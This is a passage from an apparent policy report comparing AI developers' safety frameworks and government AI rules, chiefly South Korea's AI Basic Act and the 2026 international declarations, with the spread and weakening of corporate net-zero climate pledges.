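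Naver wasn't a leader at the frontier either, so the ease of making promises that won't apply for a long time can't be the whole explanation. But Naver had more existing policy of its own for a framework to fit into. It had published AI principles in 2021 and a procedure for reviewing the ethics of its services in 2022. It also claims to have been the third company in the world to build a very large "sovereign" language model, meaning one that a country develops around its own language and industry. Version 2.0 extends the 2022 procedure to cover safety, which is easier than running a separate system.

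Access to foreign markets helps explain what Naver wrote in its framework. Naver's 2024 press release presented the framework as a way to build a "secure sovereign AI ecosystem", and the company wants to develop such systems with other countries and create tests for risks specific to each culture. A government buying its own language model probably cares more about how the model handles local politics and social divisions than about whether Naver and OpenAI use the same threshold for biological risk. Market access explains less about which companies published frameworks. Samsung sells worldwide, yet its framework contains much less of what the Seoul commitments asked for.

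G42 may have chosen a framework that Americans would recognise because of its American partners. Gulf developers rely on advanced American chips, whose export the US government controls, and a policy with detailed protections against theft might reassure both suppliers and officials. G42 also hired METR, which fits this explanation. But TII, which is in the same city and under the same export rules, published no framework. A contract or export licence that required G42 to have a framework would be much stronger evidence.

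Pressure from host governments also has trouble explaining what happened in Abu Dhabi. TII is a government-backed institute, so the authorities could have pushed it to publish more easily than they could most companies. In South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, both signatories published something, Naver within four weeks and Samsung in time for the Paris summit. The government's influence there is clearest in Naver's second framework, which takes its definition of the riskiest services from a Korean statute. This is coercive isomorphism, but it made Naver's framework more like Korean law and less like other AI companies' frameworks.

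Naver's framework is about the setting in which people use AI, while G42's does well when frameworks are catalogued and graded. The difference in the companies' advisers fits this contrast best. Naver's policy team works with the AI Policy Initiative at Seoul National University. Naver says the team consults such experts when reviewing services because ethical principles can become "a cliché" if a company doesn't know where they will apply. G42 worked with METR, which catalogues frameworks, and SaferAI, which grades them.

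But companies choose their advisers, and G42 may have gone to METR and SaferAI because it already wanted a framework that foreigners would take seriously. In that case, the advisers shaped the text but weren't the reason G42 wrote it. Naver's choice of partners also seems to have changed along with its policy. In the 2024 framework, as Naver now publishes it, the company plans to work with the Frontier Model Forum. Version 2.0 doesn't mention the Forum and instead names South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a Korean telecommunications standards association and the UN Global Compact.

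## Which governments outside the US and EU have adopted the concepts?

Naver took its definition of the riskiest services from South Korea's AI Basic Act. The Act's separate rule for very large models is closer to the company frameworks. Other governments have also written about advanced AI, and this section measures their adoption by five concepts from the frameworks: a threshold of capability or computing power, a published company framework, testing before deployment, independent evaluation, and a halting condition.

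A government can use the vocabulary of safety frameworks without imposing obligations on developers. The statement "Developers should test advanced models" only uses the vocabulary. An obligation specifies which developers must test, by when, and what happens if they don't or if a model fails. The table shows one central document for each of seven countries.

| Country | Document | Date | Legal force | Concepts |
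|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force January 2026 | Binding, with most penalties suspended for at least a year | Compute threshold, risk assessment |
| Japan | Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety | September 2024 | Voluntary | Testing |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI | May 2024 | Voluntary | Testing, independent evaluation |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | November 2025 | Voluntary | Testing, in general terms |
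| Australia | Voluntary AI Safety Standard | September 2024 | Voluntary | Testing |
| Canada | Voluntary code for advanced generative AI | September 2023 | Voluntary | Testing before release, outside audits |
| United Kingdom | Emerging processes for frontier AI safety | October 2023 | Guidance | Thresholds, testing, independent evaluation, preparing to pause |

Only the British guidance has anything like a halting condition, and only the Korean document is law.

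### Korea's rule for the largest models

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the act regulates two groups of AI systems. Article 32 covers "high-performance" AI, meaning very powerful systems. Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in sensitive settings such as medicine, hiring and lending. A system can belong to both groups.

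According to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박* (2026), a model is high-performance only if it took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, uses the most advanced technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's basic rights.

The first condition is a compute threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, it needs about 0.9 × 10²⁶, which is under. A developer can calculate this before training begins, but has to test a model to know whether it has crossed a capability threshold.

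But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues for dropping this criterion and having Korea's AI safety institute test systems after deployment. That would base oversight on how systems perform, but the institute would find dangerous abilities only after customers had access to them.

Korean officials chose the 10²⁶ threshold partly because American rules used it, but the duties attached to it are more specific to Korea. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's summary of the September 2025 drafts, describes a developer's duty to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The developer must report to the ministry within three months of confirmation that the system is covered, and every year after that. It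 must also report an important change or new risk within one month, and a serious incident within seven days. Non-binding guidelines explain how to measure computing power and red-team a model.

Suppose Alder, the stricter of the two hypothetical companies, trains a model that meets all three conditions, and tests show that it helps novices make a biological weapon. Under the draft rules, as Baker Botts describes them, Alder must assess and reduce the danger and report to the ministry. It does not have to publish a framework, hire an outside evaluator or withhold a model that reaches a given level of ability. It should "stop or roll back problematic releases as needed", but as part of managing incidents, once something has gone wrong.

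The drafts require operators of high-impact AI to publish their policies. For example, a company that sells a system for screening loan applications must post the main points of its risk management plan on its website, while the developer of the largest model reports to the ministry. The Seoul commitments had called for the developers of the most capable models to publish their policies.

### How much does the Korean law require in practice?

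The penalties are small. The maximum fine in the draft decree is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), according to the Korean law firm BKL, compared with up to $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. For at least the first year, the ministry will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations.

It is also unclear whether the rule for high-performance AI applies to anyone. Two days before the Act took effect, the ministry's head of AI policy, Kim Kyung-man, told reporters that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria (ZDNet Korea, *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐*, 2026). In a post, Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung described the rule as preparation for superintelligent AI trained with about 10²⁶ operations, and said that no such AI existed (quoted in ZDNet Korea, *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야*, 2026).

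Four months later, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶, using outside estimates. If the estimates are right, reaching that amount of computing power does not make a model superintelligent, and Ryu was treating the threshold as much higher than it is. Kim could still be correct, because a model must also be advanced enough and threaten basic rights seriously enough, and both conditions are matters of judgement. The ministry can therefore keep the American threshold and still decide that the rule covers nobody.

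The detailed duties were not final in August 2026 either, seven months after the law took effect. Developers already had a duty to ensure safety, but the ministry's notice on how to comply with Article 32 was still a draft. On 24 August, the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the government had finished revising the Act.

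Most Korean companies have more immediate concerns. Cho (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*, reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, 212 of them about transparency, such as how to label AI-generated content. Naver borrowed from the law's rules on high-impact AI rather than its compute threshold. So far, the parts of the law that apply to ordinary products have had more visible influence than the part that resembles a frontier framework.

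Korean officials say openly that they watch other governments. Ryu promised that Korea would follow regulation abroad and would never be the first country to apply a rule. He wants to avoid putting Korean companies at a disadvantage, which fits Simmons and colleagues' definition of competition. In September 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow AI down, arguing that slowing down is different for a country that is still catching up than for a leading one (Park 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'*). He also wanted effective controls on AI.

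The ministry's planned budget for next year allocates over 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion to safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, according to Park's *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres cost far more than evaluators. Still, the ministry expects to check developers' risk reports, so it will need people who can judge the tests behind them.

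### Korea's safety institute and its ethics principles

Staff at Korea's AI safety institute, which is part of the state research institute ETRI, translated and explained the EU Code of Practice in Choi, Song and colleagues' *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*. Korean developers can therefore read detailed European rules on frameworks in Korean, although the Korean government has not adopted those rules.

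ETRI had also studied company practices before the Act existed. *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (Jeong, 2024) compared Korean and foreign experts' opinions of practices such as testing for dangerous capabilities and pausing the training of dangerous models. Jeong describes a path in which companies try out practices, the best of these enter government guidelines and standards, and legislators then write them into law. Risk assessment has followed this path in Korea, but pausing training has not.

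In June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. According to IANS's *South Korea Joins OpenAI's AI Security Alliance as 4th Nation* (2026), the two will work on a global framework for evaluating AI security and exchange technical information so that Korea can build tests suited to its language and society. OpenAI already had agreements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan.

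Tests in Korean could find weaknesses that evaluators who only speak English would miss, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. But in its announcement, the ministry did not promise Korean testers access to models before release or say what would happen if a model did badly, and the two sides still had to settle the details. The agreement gives evaluation methods a way to spread, but does not yet oblige OpenAI to submit to independent evaluation.

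The government then approved a set of national ethics principles on 24 August, the same day the software companies asked it to delay the safety notice. The set contains three values (human dignity, the common good and sustainability) and seven principles, including safety, accountability and transparency (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, and there are no penalties.

The preface to Korea's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* (2026) covers concerns far from those of the frameworks: people depending too much on AI, unpaid use of creative work, changing jobs and disinformation. For humanity as a whole, it lists strain on resources and the environment, and effects on future generations. Naver's first framework, by contrast, started from the danger that AI could disempower the human species.

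The principles call for safety measures that match the level of risk, but a company could agree to that without setting a threshold. Companies objected to a more concrete recommendation to disclose the sources of copyrighted training material. One manager told the newspaper that the recommendation, though voluntary, could influence the regulation now under discussion. Companies in both Korea and China read voluntary texts for hints about future law.

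### Japan and Singapore publish methods

In 2025, Japan passed a law to promote AI, but it contains no fines. The Japan AI Safety Institute has done more specific safety work, publishing guides in September 2024 on what to evaluate in an AI system and how to red-team one. The guides help developers that have decided to test their models, but don't require testing.

The institute has also published a report on AI safety in Japan and an Activity Map that sorts safety work into 15 kinds. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) summarises each kind in a sentence. One kind is evaluation and red-teaming. Another is work to "establish, implement, and disclose" policies for governing AI and managing its risks, which is close to publishing a framework. None of the 15 summaries mentions a threshold or stopping.

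The map's sources help explain why it leaves out the promises to set thresholds and halt. The institute based the map on the Hiroshima AI Process, an agreement among the G7 countries, and on the governments' Seoul Declaration. Those promises were in the separate company commitments, so the institute could follow the Declaration faithfully without including them.

Singapore's main document, the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, has a chapter on testing and recommends that outsiders check developers' work. In 2025 the Singapore Consensus set out research priorities for AI safety. The country's AI safety institute develops evaluation tools and shared good practices. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, was pleased that OpenAI had mentioned the institute in an article on safety standards, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier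 AI safeguards*.

Neither country has many frontier developers to regulate. A Singaporean rule about model weights, for example, would affect few companies. Good tests may be a more useful contribution, because any laboratory in the world can use them. But the developers with the most dangerous models can also ignore them.

### India and Australia rely on existing law

In March 2024, India's technology ministry took a much stricter approach, telling companies to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. It dropped the requirement within two weeks, after start-ups protested. India's November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and recommend a national database of AI incidents. Such a database can show regulators which harms are common, but the frameworks are mainly meant to prevent severe harms from happening even once.

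Australia also considered binding rules. In September 2024 it published ten voluntary guardrails, including one on testing, and consulted on making similar ones mandatory in high-risk settings. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing law and a new safety institute. Existing law works reasonably well when an AI system discriminates against a job applicant or misleads a customer, since the victim can complain and a court can award damages. But it is poorly suited to a model that might help start an epidemic, because the important decision has to be made before anyone is hurt.

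Canada's 2023 voluntary code goes further than Australia's standard in one respect, by having developers of systems for public use promise outside audits before release. A Canadian bill to regulate AI lapsed in January 2025. Britain has the most complete set of concepts in the table and one of the most experienced testing institutes, but its guidance remains voluntary.

### World leaders call for mandatory testing

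On 21 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, political leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement initiated by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

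It also asks members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. An AI body would currently have no equivalent to weighing uranium, because governments have not agreed how to measure whether a model is too dangerous.

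Of the seven countries in the table, Australia, Canada and Singapore signed at the start. South Korea, Japan, India and Britain did not, nor did the United States or China.

Seven weeks later, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a second text, the Paris Declaration. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral signed this one too. The table compares both texts with the Seoul commitments, using the version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

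| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Leaders' call (September 2026) | Paris Declaration (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes promises | Companies | Nobody; leaders make requests | Governments and companies |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | Would bring states together, but are undefined | None |
| Framework | Each company publishes one | "Transparent safety protocols" | A common framework, still to be written |
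| Testing | Before deployment | Mandatory before deployment | Shared methods and published results |
| Independent evaluation | Explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part | Yes, with sufficient access | Yes, "where appropriate" |
| Halting | Stop if the risk cannot be kept below the threshold | None | A way to shut models down |

The leaders' call is stronger than the Seoul commitments on testing and outside evaluation, but weaker on what companies should do with the results. A company could meet its terms and still release a model that testing had shown to be dangerous. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the leaders did not ask for a slowdown either.

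Mandatory testing would also require government action. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement binds nobody and creates no testing regime. Each signatory could introduce mandatory testing at home, but none promised to. Australia's prime minister signed nine months after his government had chosen to rely on existing law. The foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates also signed, though his country's Technology Innovation Institute still had not published its promised framework.

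In the Paris Declaration, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This covers situations like the 2026 incidents, but the declaration does not say when a company must use these mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and that it sets no shared limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign it.

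Mistral's signature is notable because the company had still not published a framework 21 months after the Seoul deadline. It has now promised to disclose its models' known risks and to work on a clear governance structure, but it could do both without writing a framework.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments. The declaration changed within a day of its release. The Dutch version of 10 November adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, and adds "verification" to the list of urgent tasks. According to the Canadian page, the statement was open to new endorsements, but neither page explains the new wording.

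Japan signed the declaration but may not intend to regulate as Europe does. After the meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The declaration allows this by leaving safety standards to "competent national authorities".

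### What can a comparison of many policies establish?

Researchers can read the documents from seven countries one by one. With more countries, they have to count or automate, and both methods detect vocabulary more easily than obligations.

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) records whether certain goals, approaches and principles appear in 74 national AI strategies, which are mostly plans for research, skills and economic growth. Of these, 71 support research and 68 include ethical AI. Only 23 include human rights as a goal, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation.

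Governments agree far more about the principle of ethical AI than about making rules for it. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence-within-convergence" and warn of ethics washing, in which a government uses ethical language without acting on it. However, a government may still regulate AI through a law that its AI strategy never mentioned.

The study found ethical AI in 92% of strategies, which shows wide agreement, but it is weaker evidence that strategies have become more alike over time, because the share could have been just as high at the beginning. Faveri and Bhasin added up the codes for each year, so years with more new strategies tend to have higher totals whatever the strategies contain. They also left out documents that were not in English and counted updates as separate strategies. The frameworks' five concepts were not among the main categories they report, so a country could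 match all the common categories and still have no policy on frontier models.

Semitsu and colleagues, at the Japan AI Safety Institute, tried to automate the comparison. They compared the British institute's research agenda with nine other documents, including Korea's AI Basic Act. A language model extracted the safety activities in each document and sorted them into the 15 kinds on the Activity Map. Five other models then summarised and compared each pair of documents, and scored their similarity on every activity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

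The scores depended heavily on which model produced them, even though all five models had the same instructions and the same extracted activities. The scores might have differed more if each model had also done its own extraction. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models, which should reduce the effect of one model's quirks but would not correct a mistake that all the models make.

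Three human experts also scored two of the pairs, which compared the British agenda with President Biden's executive order and with President Trump's AI action plan. The experts mostly agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average, enough to turn "partial overlap" into "slight overlap" or "nearly identical". The experts had seen the models' summaries before scoring, which may have made them agree more than if they had read the documents separately.

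The scale is also a poor guide to whether rules were borrowed. A pair of documents automatically scores 0 on an activity if one of them does not mention it, the same score as if the two mostly differ. A high score on evaluation would mean that Korea's Act and the British agenda both discuss testing, but the Act regulates companies while the agenda describes what an institute plans to study. To find out whether Korea had borrowed an obligation, a researcher would still have to check who must do the testing, by what date, and with what penalty.

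## What does the spread of net-zero pledges show?

Net-zero pledges by large companies are also voluntary promises about a global danger, and they have spread much further than AI safety frameworks. A company with a net-zero target promises that by a certain year it will remove as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it still emits, or pay someone else to do so. Most of these targets are due between 2040 and 2050, but many companies also had ordinary emissions targets for 2020, and researchers have checked what happened to those.

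### Rapid growth, then a plateau

The Net Zero Tracker, a consortium of four research groups, follows about 2,000 of the world's largest listed companies. The table combines the consortium's counts from Sustainable Investor's *“Significant Share” of Firms Lacking Emission Reduction Targets*, Straub, Smit and colleagues' *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) and Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026).

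| Date | Companies with a net-zero or similar target | Change since previous count |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 417 | |
| June 2022 | 702 | +285 |
| 2023 | 929 | +227 |
| 2024 | 1,145 | +216 |
| September 2025 | 1,245 | +100 |
| November 2026 | 1,246 | +1 |

Some of the growth came from better data collection, especially in languages other than English. Still, the spread had barely begun at the end of 2019. A 2026 study by Simon Dietz and Nikolaus Hastreiter, which Klement summarises in *About those net zero targets*, found only 70 companies with long-term net-zero targets at that point, in a sample of similar size.

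Imitation could produce this pattern, but companies also had common reasons to act. In 2018 the UN's panel of climate scientists concluded that holding warming to about 1.5°C meant reaching net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050. By the end of 2020, more than 120 countries had net-zero targets. A company could have chosen 2050 without looking at any other, so the shared date is poor evidence of copying.

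Several organisations helped to spread net-zero pledges. The UN's Race to Zero campaign set minimum criteria for the companies, cities and regions that joined it. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) wrote a detailed standard for companies, and it also sells validation and keeps a public register of the results. Miljö & Utveckling's *Företagens klimatmål ökar* explains that a company can publicly commit to setting a target before it has one, but the SBTi lists it as validated only after checking the target. By the end of 2025, 9,764 companies had validated targets, 40% more than a year earlier, according to Cleanfax's *More Companies Committed to Validated Emission Targets*. METR similarly wrote a template for AI developers, but it does not certify their frameworks.

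Banks and investors were supposed to spread the pledges further, because they can pressure the companies they finance. Around the Glasgow climate summit of 2021, hundreds of them formed the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero and, according to The Japan Times (2024), vowed to put $130 trillion into cutting emissions and financing the energy transition. Its banking group, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, grew to nearly 150 banks with more than 40% of the world's banking assets (Mexico Business News, *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down*, 2025).

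### What do the targets contain?

Counting net-zero targets makes them look stronger than they are, just as counting the parts of AI frameworks does for the frameworks. The tracker checks whether each target meets minimum criteria. The company must have formally adopted it, set an interim goal, published a plan and annual progress reports, covered all greenhouse gases, and explained how it will use carbon credits (payments for emissions cuts elsewhere). In 2025, only 90 of the 1,245 companies with targets (7%) met all the criteria. By November 2026, the share was 11%.

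Companies do best on the criteria that mainly require a document. In 2026, 78% of those with targets had an implementation plan, up from 69% in 2025. They do worse on what the target covers. Many leave out Scope 3 emissions, those of their suppliers and customers, which can be most of the total. *Emission Impossible*, a study by the Conference Board, a business group, reports that 82% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index disclose their Scope 3 emissions but only 33% have an explicit target for reducing them.

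Joining the UN campaign did not guarantee a complete target either. Straub and colleagues compared members with non-members among regions, cities and companies, and in every group fewer than 14% of targets met all the criteria in 2025.

### A third of the targets for 2020 disappeared

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) studied 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. It used companies' answers to a large disclosure survey and counted only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

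They found that 633 companies (61%) had met their targets, 88 (8.5%) had missed them, and the other 320 (31%) never reported an outcome. Finnair, for example, did not mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements and had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Some of the companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones. But Jiang and colleagues could use the companies' own data to check the disappeared targets that were fixed cuts in total emissions, and 63% of the companies with such targets would have missed them. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets in total, more than three times the number of official failures.

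The failures drew little attention. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets. News media covered three of the 88 failures, and in all three cases the company had admitted the failure in its own report. Jiang and colleagues found that failure had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. But when the same companies announced their targets, their media sentiment and ratings had improved. A company could therefore benefit from setting a target and face no detectable penalty for missing it. Meyer and Rowan would expect ceremonial adoption under these conditions.

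The exceptions were Kraft Heinz and FedEx. After news headlines reported their failures, their shares fell by about 6% and 4%, respectively, relative to the returns expected from market movements, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, investors punish companies only when they admit failure.

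### Did the pledges change what companies did?

Meeting a target doesn't show that the target caused the cut in emissions. A company might have replaced an old factory anyway, and one that already plans to do so has the most reason to announce a target. Similarly, the SBTi's totals count validated targets, so they cannot show whether companies with validated targets cut emissions faster than similar companies without them. NewClimate Institute, one of the groups behind the tracker, criticises the accountability system for rewarding ambition over action, and says that companies with SBTi-validated targets can still be on a path that is incompatible with 1.5°C.

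*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner, 2024), the most careful study of this problem, uses official records of bank lending in 19 European countries. The largest banks and those already most exposed to polluting industries were the most likely to make climate commitments, so simply comparing banks that made commitments with those that didn't would be misleading. The study instead compares how much the two groups changed their lending.

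At least in Europe, banks' net-zero commitments did not change their lending or spread to their borrowers. The early version of *Business as Usual* found that banks with commitments had reduced lending to the industries they had targeted, but their lending did not change differently from other banks'. The later version found that these banks did not lend more to renewable energy projects either. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or cut their verified emissions, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. The banks did, however, get better environmental ratings.

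The answer is less clear for companies in general. Dietz and Hastreiter found that emissions were about 15% lower on average three years after a company adopted a net-zero target, but the result was not statistically significant, so it could reflect either chance or a real effect. The Conference Board's *84% of Big US Companies Have Climate Targets* (2026) reports that 58% of S&P 500 companies with targets for their direct emissions have had flat or rising direct emissions since 2021.

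The best sign that companies changed their conduct is what they buy. Between 2021 and 2025, the median S&P 500 company's emissions from purchased electricity fell by about 39% when calculated from the local grid, and by 59% when contracts for renewable power were also counted. The 39% fall is partly due to cleaner power stations that companies did not build. The larger fall with contracts included suggests that companies signed many of them, and a climate target is an obvious reason to do so.

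Carbon removal is an even clearer case, because a company has little reason to buy it without a climate promise to keep. Straub and colleagues report that by September 2025 buyers had contracted for $1.2 billion of removals from forests, and that Microsoft alone accounted for 28.7 million tonnes. These pledges were more than ceremonial, since companies spent money on them. But a forest can burn down, while carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years. This is what Bromley and Powell call decoupling between means and ends, in which an organization carries out a policy that may not achieve its goal.

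### The alliances collapsed, but most targets survived

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began losing members in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the American presidential election promising more oil and gas (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors (Insurance Journal, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025). North American banks left first, followed by banks in Japan, Australia and Europe.

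In April 2025 the alliance loosened its rules on alignment with the Paris climate agreement. Banks kept leaving, perhaps because easier targets did little for members that feared an antitrust case. The remaining banks voted to end the alliance, and it closed on 3 October 2025. Its guidance is still public. ESG Dive (2025) reported that the equivalent group for asset managers had suspended its work in January, shortly after BlackRock left. In October the group dropped its requirement that members aim for net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

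Some members that left an alliance kept their targets. Of the six largest American banks, only Wells Fargo had dropped its targets by March 2025, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* (2025). Of the governments and companies in the tracker, 92% had the same or a similar target status in 2026 as in 2025. The number of validated targets grew by 40% in the year the banking alliance closed, though only 11% of the companies that had them by the end of that year were in North America.

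Many companies have weakened a target without removing it. Backtracking was more widespread than the tracker's head, John Lang, suggested in September 2025, when he said it was "confined to fossil fuels and their financiers", as quoted by Blavatnik School of Government (2025). The 30 largest food and agriculture companies had dropped ten of their near-term targets in six months and added none, according to his own organisation's report that month. A year later the tracker examined the world's 50 largest listed companies, and its findings suggested that more were weakening or dropping targets than strengthening them. Banks and oil companies were still the main ones backtracking.

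Harvard researchers tracked American companies' climate targets from 2000 to 2024. Market Business News' *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* reports that, in their database, 83% of companies that announced a target revised it before it fell due. About 42% of the revisions lowered the target and 15% raised it, so about 74% of the revisions that changed the target's level lowered it. Zhu found almost the same share, 75%, for AI commitments. The match is partly luck, since Zhu counted individual promises, but companies in both fields loosen their promises much more often than they tighten them.

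Net Zero Tracker warned in July 2026 that some apparent backtracking came from new definitions or corrected records. But in the Conference Board's poll, 55% of sustainability executives named cost or competing uses of capital, including investment in AI, as the top reason their companies might delay or adjust a target.

Disclosure law has given companies a reason to keep reporting even where the alliances have gone. By September 2025, 36 jurisdictions had adopted common international climate disclosure standards or were introducing them, although the European Union had weakened or delayed its own rules. But Jiang and colleagues found that targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure. They suggest that companies there were under more pressure to meet their targets, so dropping a target did them less harm than missing it publicly.

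California's SB 53 only partly guards against this, because an AI developer can still remove a difficult promise before it applies, as long as the developer justifies the change.

### How do climate pledges compare with AI frameworks?

| Feature | Net-zero pledges | AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of measurement | Tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent | None for catastrophic risk |
| Adopters | 1,246 of 1,957 large listed companies | Twelve developers |
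| Independent certification | The SBTi validates targets | None, though Illinois will require audits |
| Cost of compliance | Mostly gradual investment over decades | Testing and security now, and possibly a sudden halt |
| Competitive pressure | Strongest where the product itself causes emissions | Strong, among a few direct rivals |
| Visibility of failure | Outsiders can often calculate it, but few do | Accidents make news, while broken rules can stay hidden |

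The shared unit, tonnes of carbon, matters most. It let Jiang and colleagues work out that many companies had missed targets they no longer mentioned. If an AI developer deletes a capability threshold, outsiders have no public figures to show whether its latest model had crossed it. NewClimate Institute points out that Scope 3 figures may not be comparable from one year to the next, but a rough common measure is much better than twelve separate definitions of "meaningful" help with a weapon.

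The SBTi's certification model would be harder to copy for AI frameworks than it looks. The SBTi has thousands of customers, so it can refuse one without much financial risk. A certifier of AI frameworks would have about a dozen, and losing two or three could ruin it. It would also have to check what companies do, because the SBTi's experience shows that approving a company's promise is weak evidence that the company will keep it.

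Competition makes AI developers more like oil companies than like most companies with climate targets. A hospital chain can buy renewable electricity without changing what it sells, but an oil company's main product causes the emissions. In the study of 2020 targets, health care and finance companies met their targets most often, and energy and materials companies least often. About 39% of energy companies' targets disappeared. A halting condition also applies to a developer's main product, so energy companies' record is a better guide to how such promises fare than the average for all companies.

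What happened to the banking alliance applies less directly to AI safety frameworks. The Seoul signatories each set their own thresholds, so critics have less of an agreement between competitors to attack. A promise among developers to halt at the same threshold would set a stronger standard but carry more legal risk. The climate record suggests that companies' individual policies can outlast a joint body, but that companies will keep weakening them afterwards.

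Partial success is worth much less in preventing AI catastrophes than in cutting emissions. If only 61% of companies meet their emissions targets, the atmosphere still contains less carbon dioxide than if nobody had tried, and a company that gets halfway to its target has done about half the good. But if eleven AI developers withheld models that could help start an epidemic and a twelfth released a similar one, people who wanted to start an epidemic would use that model.
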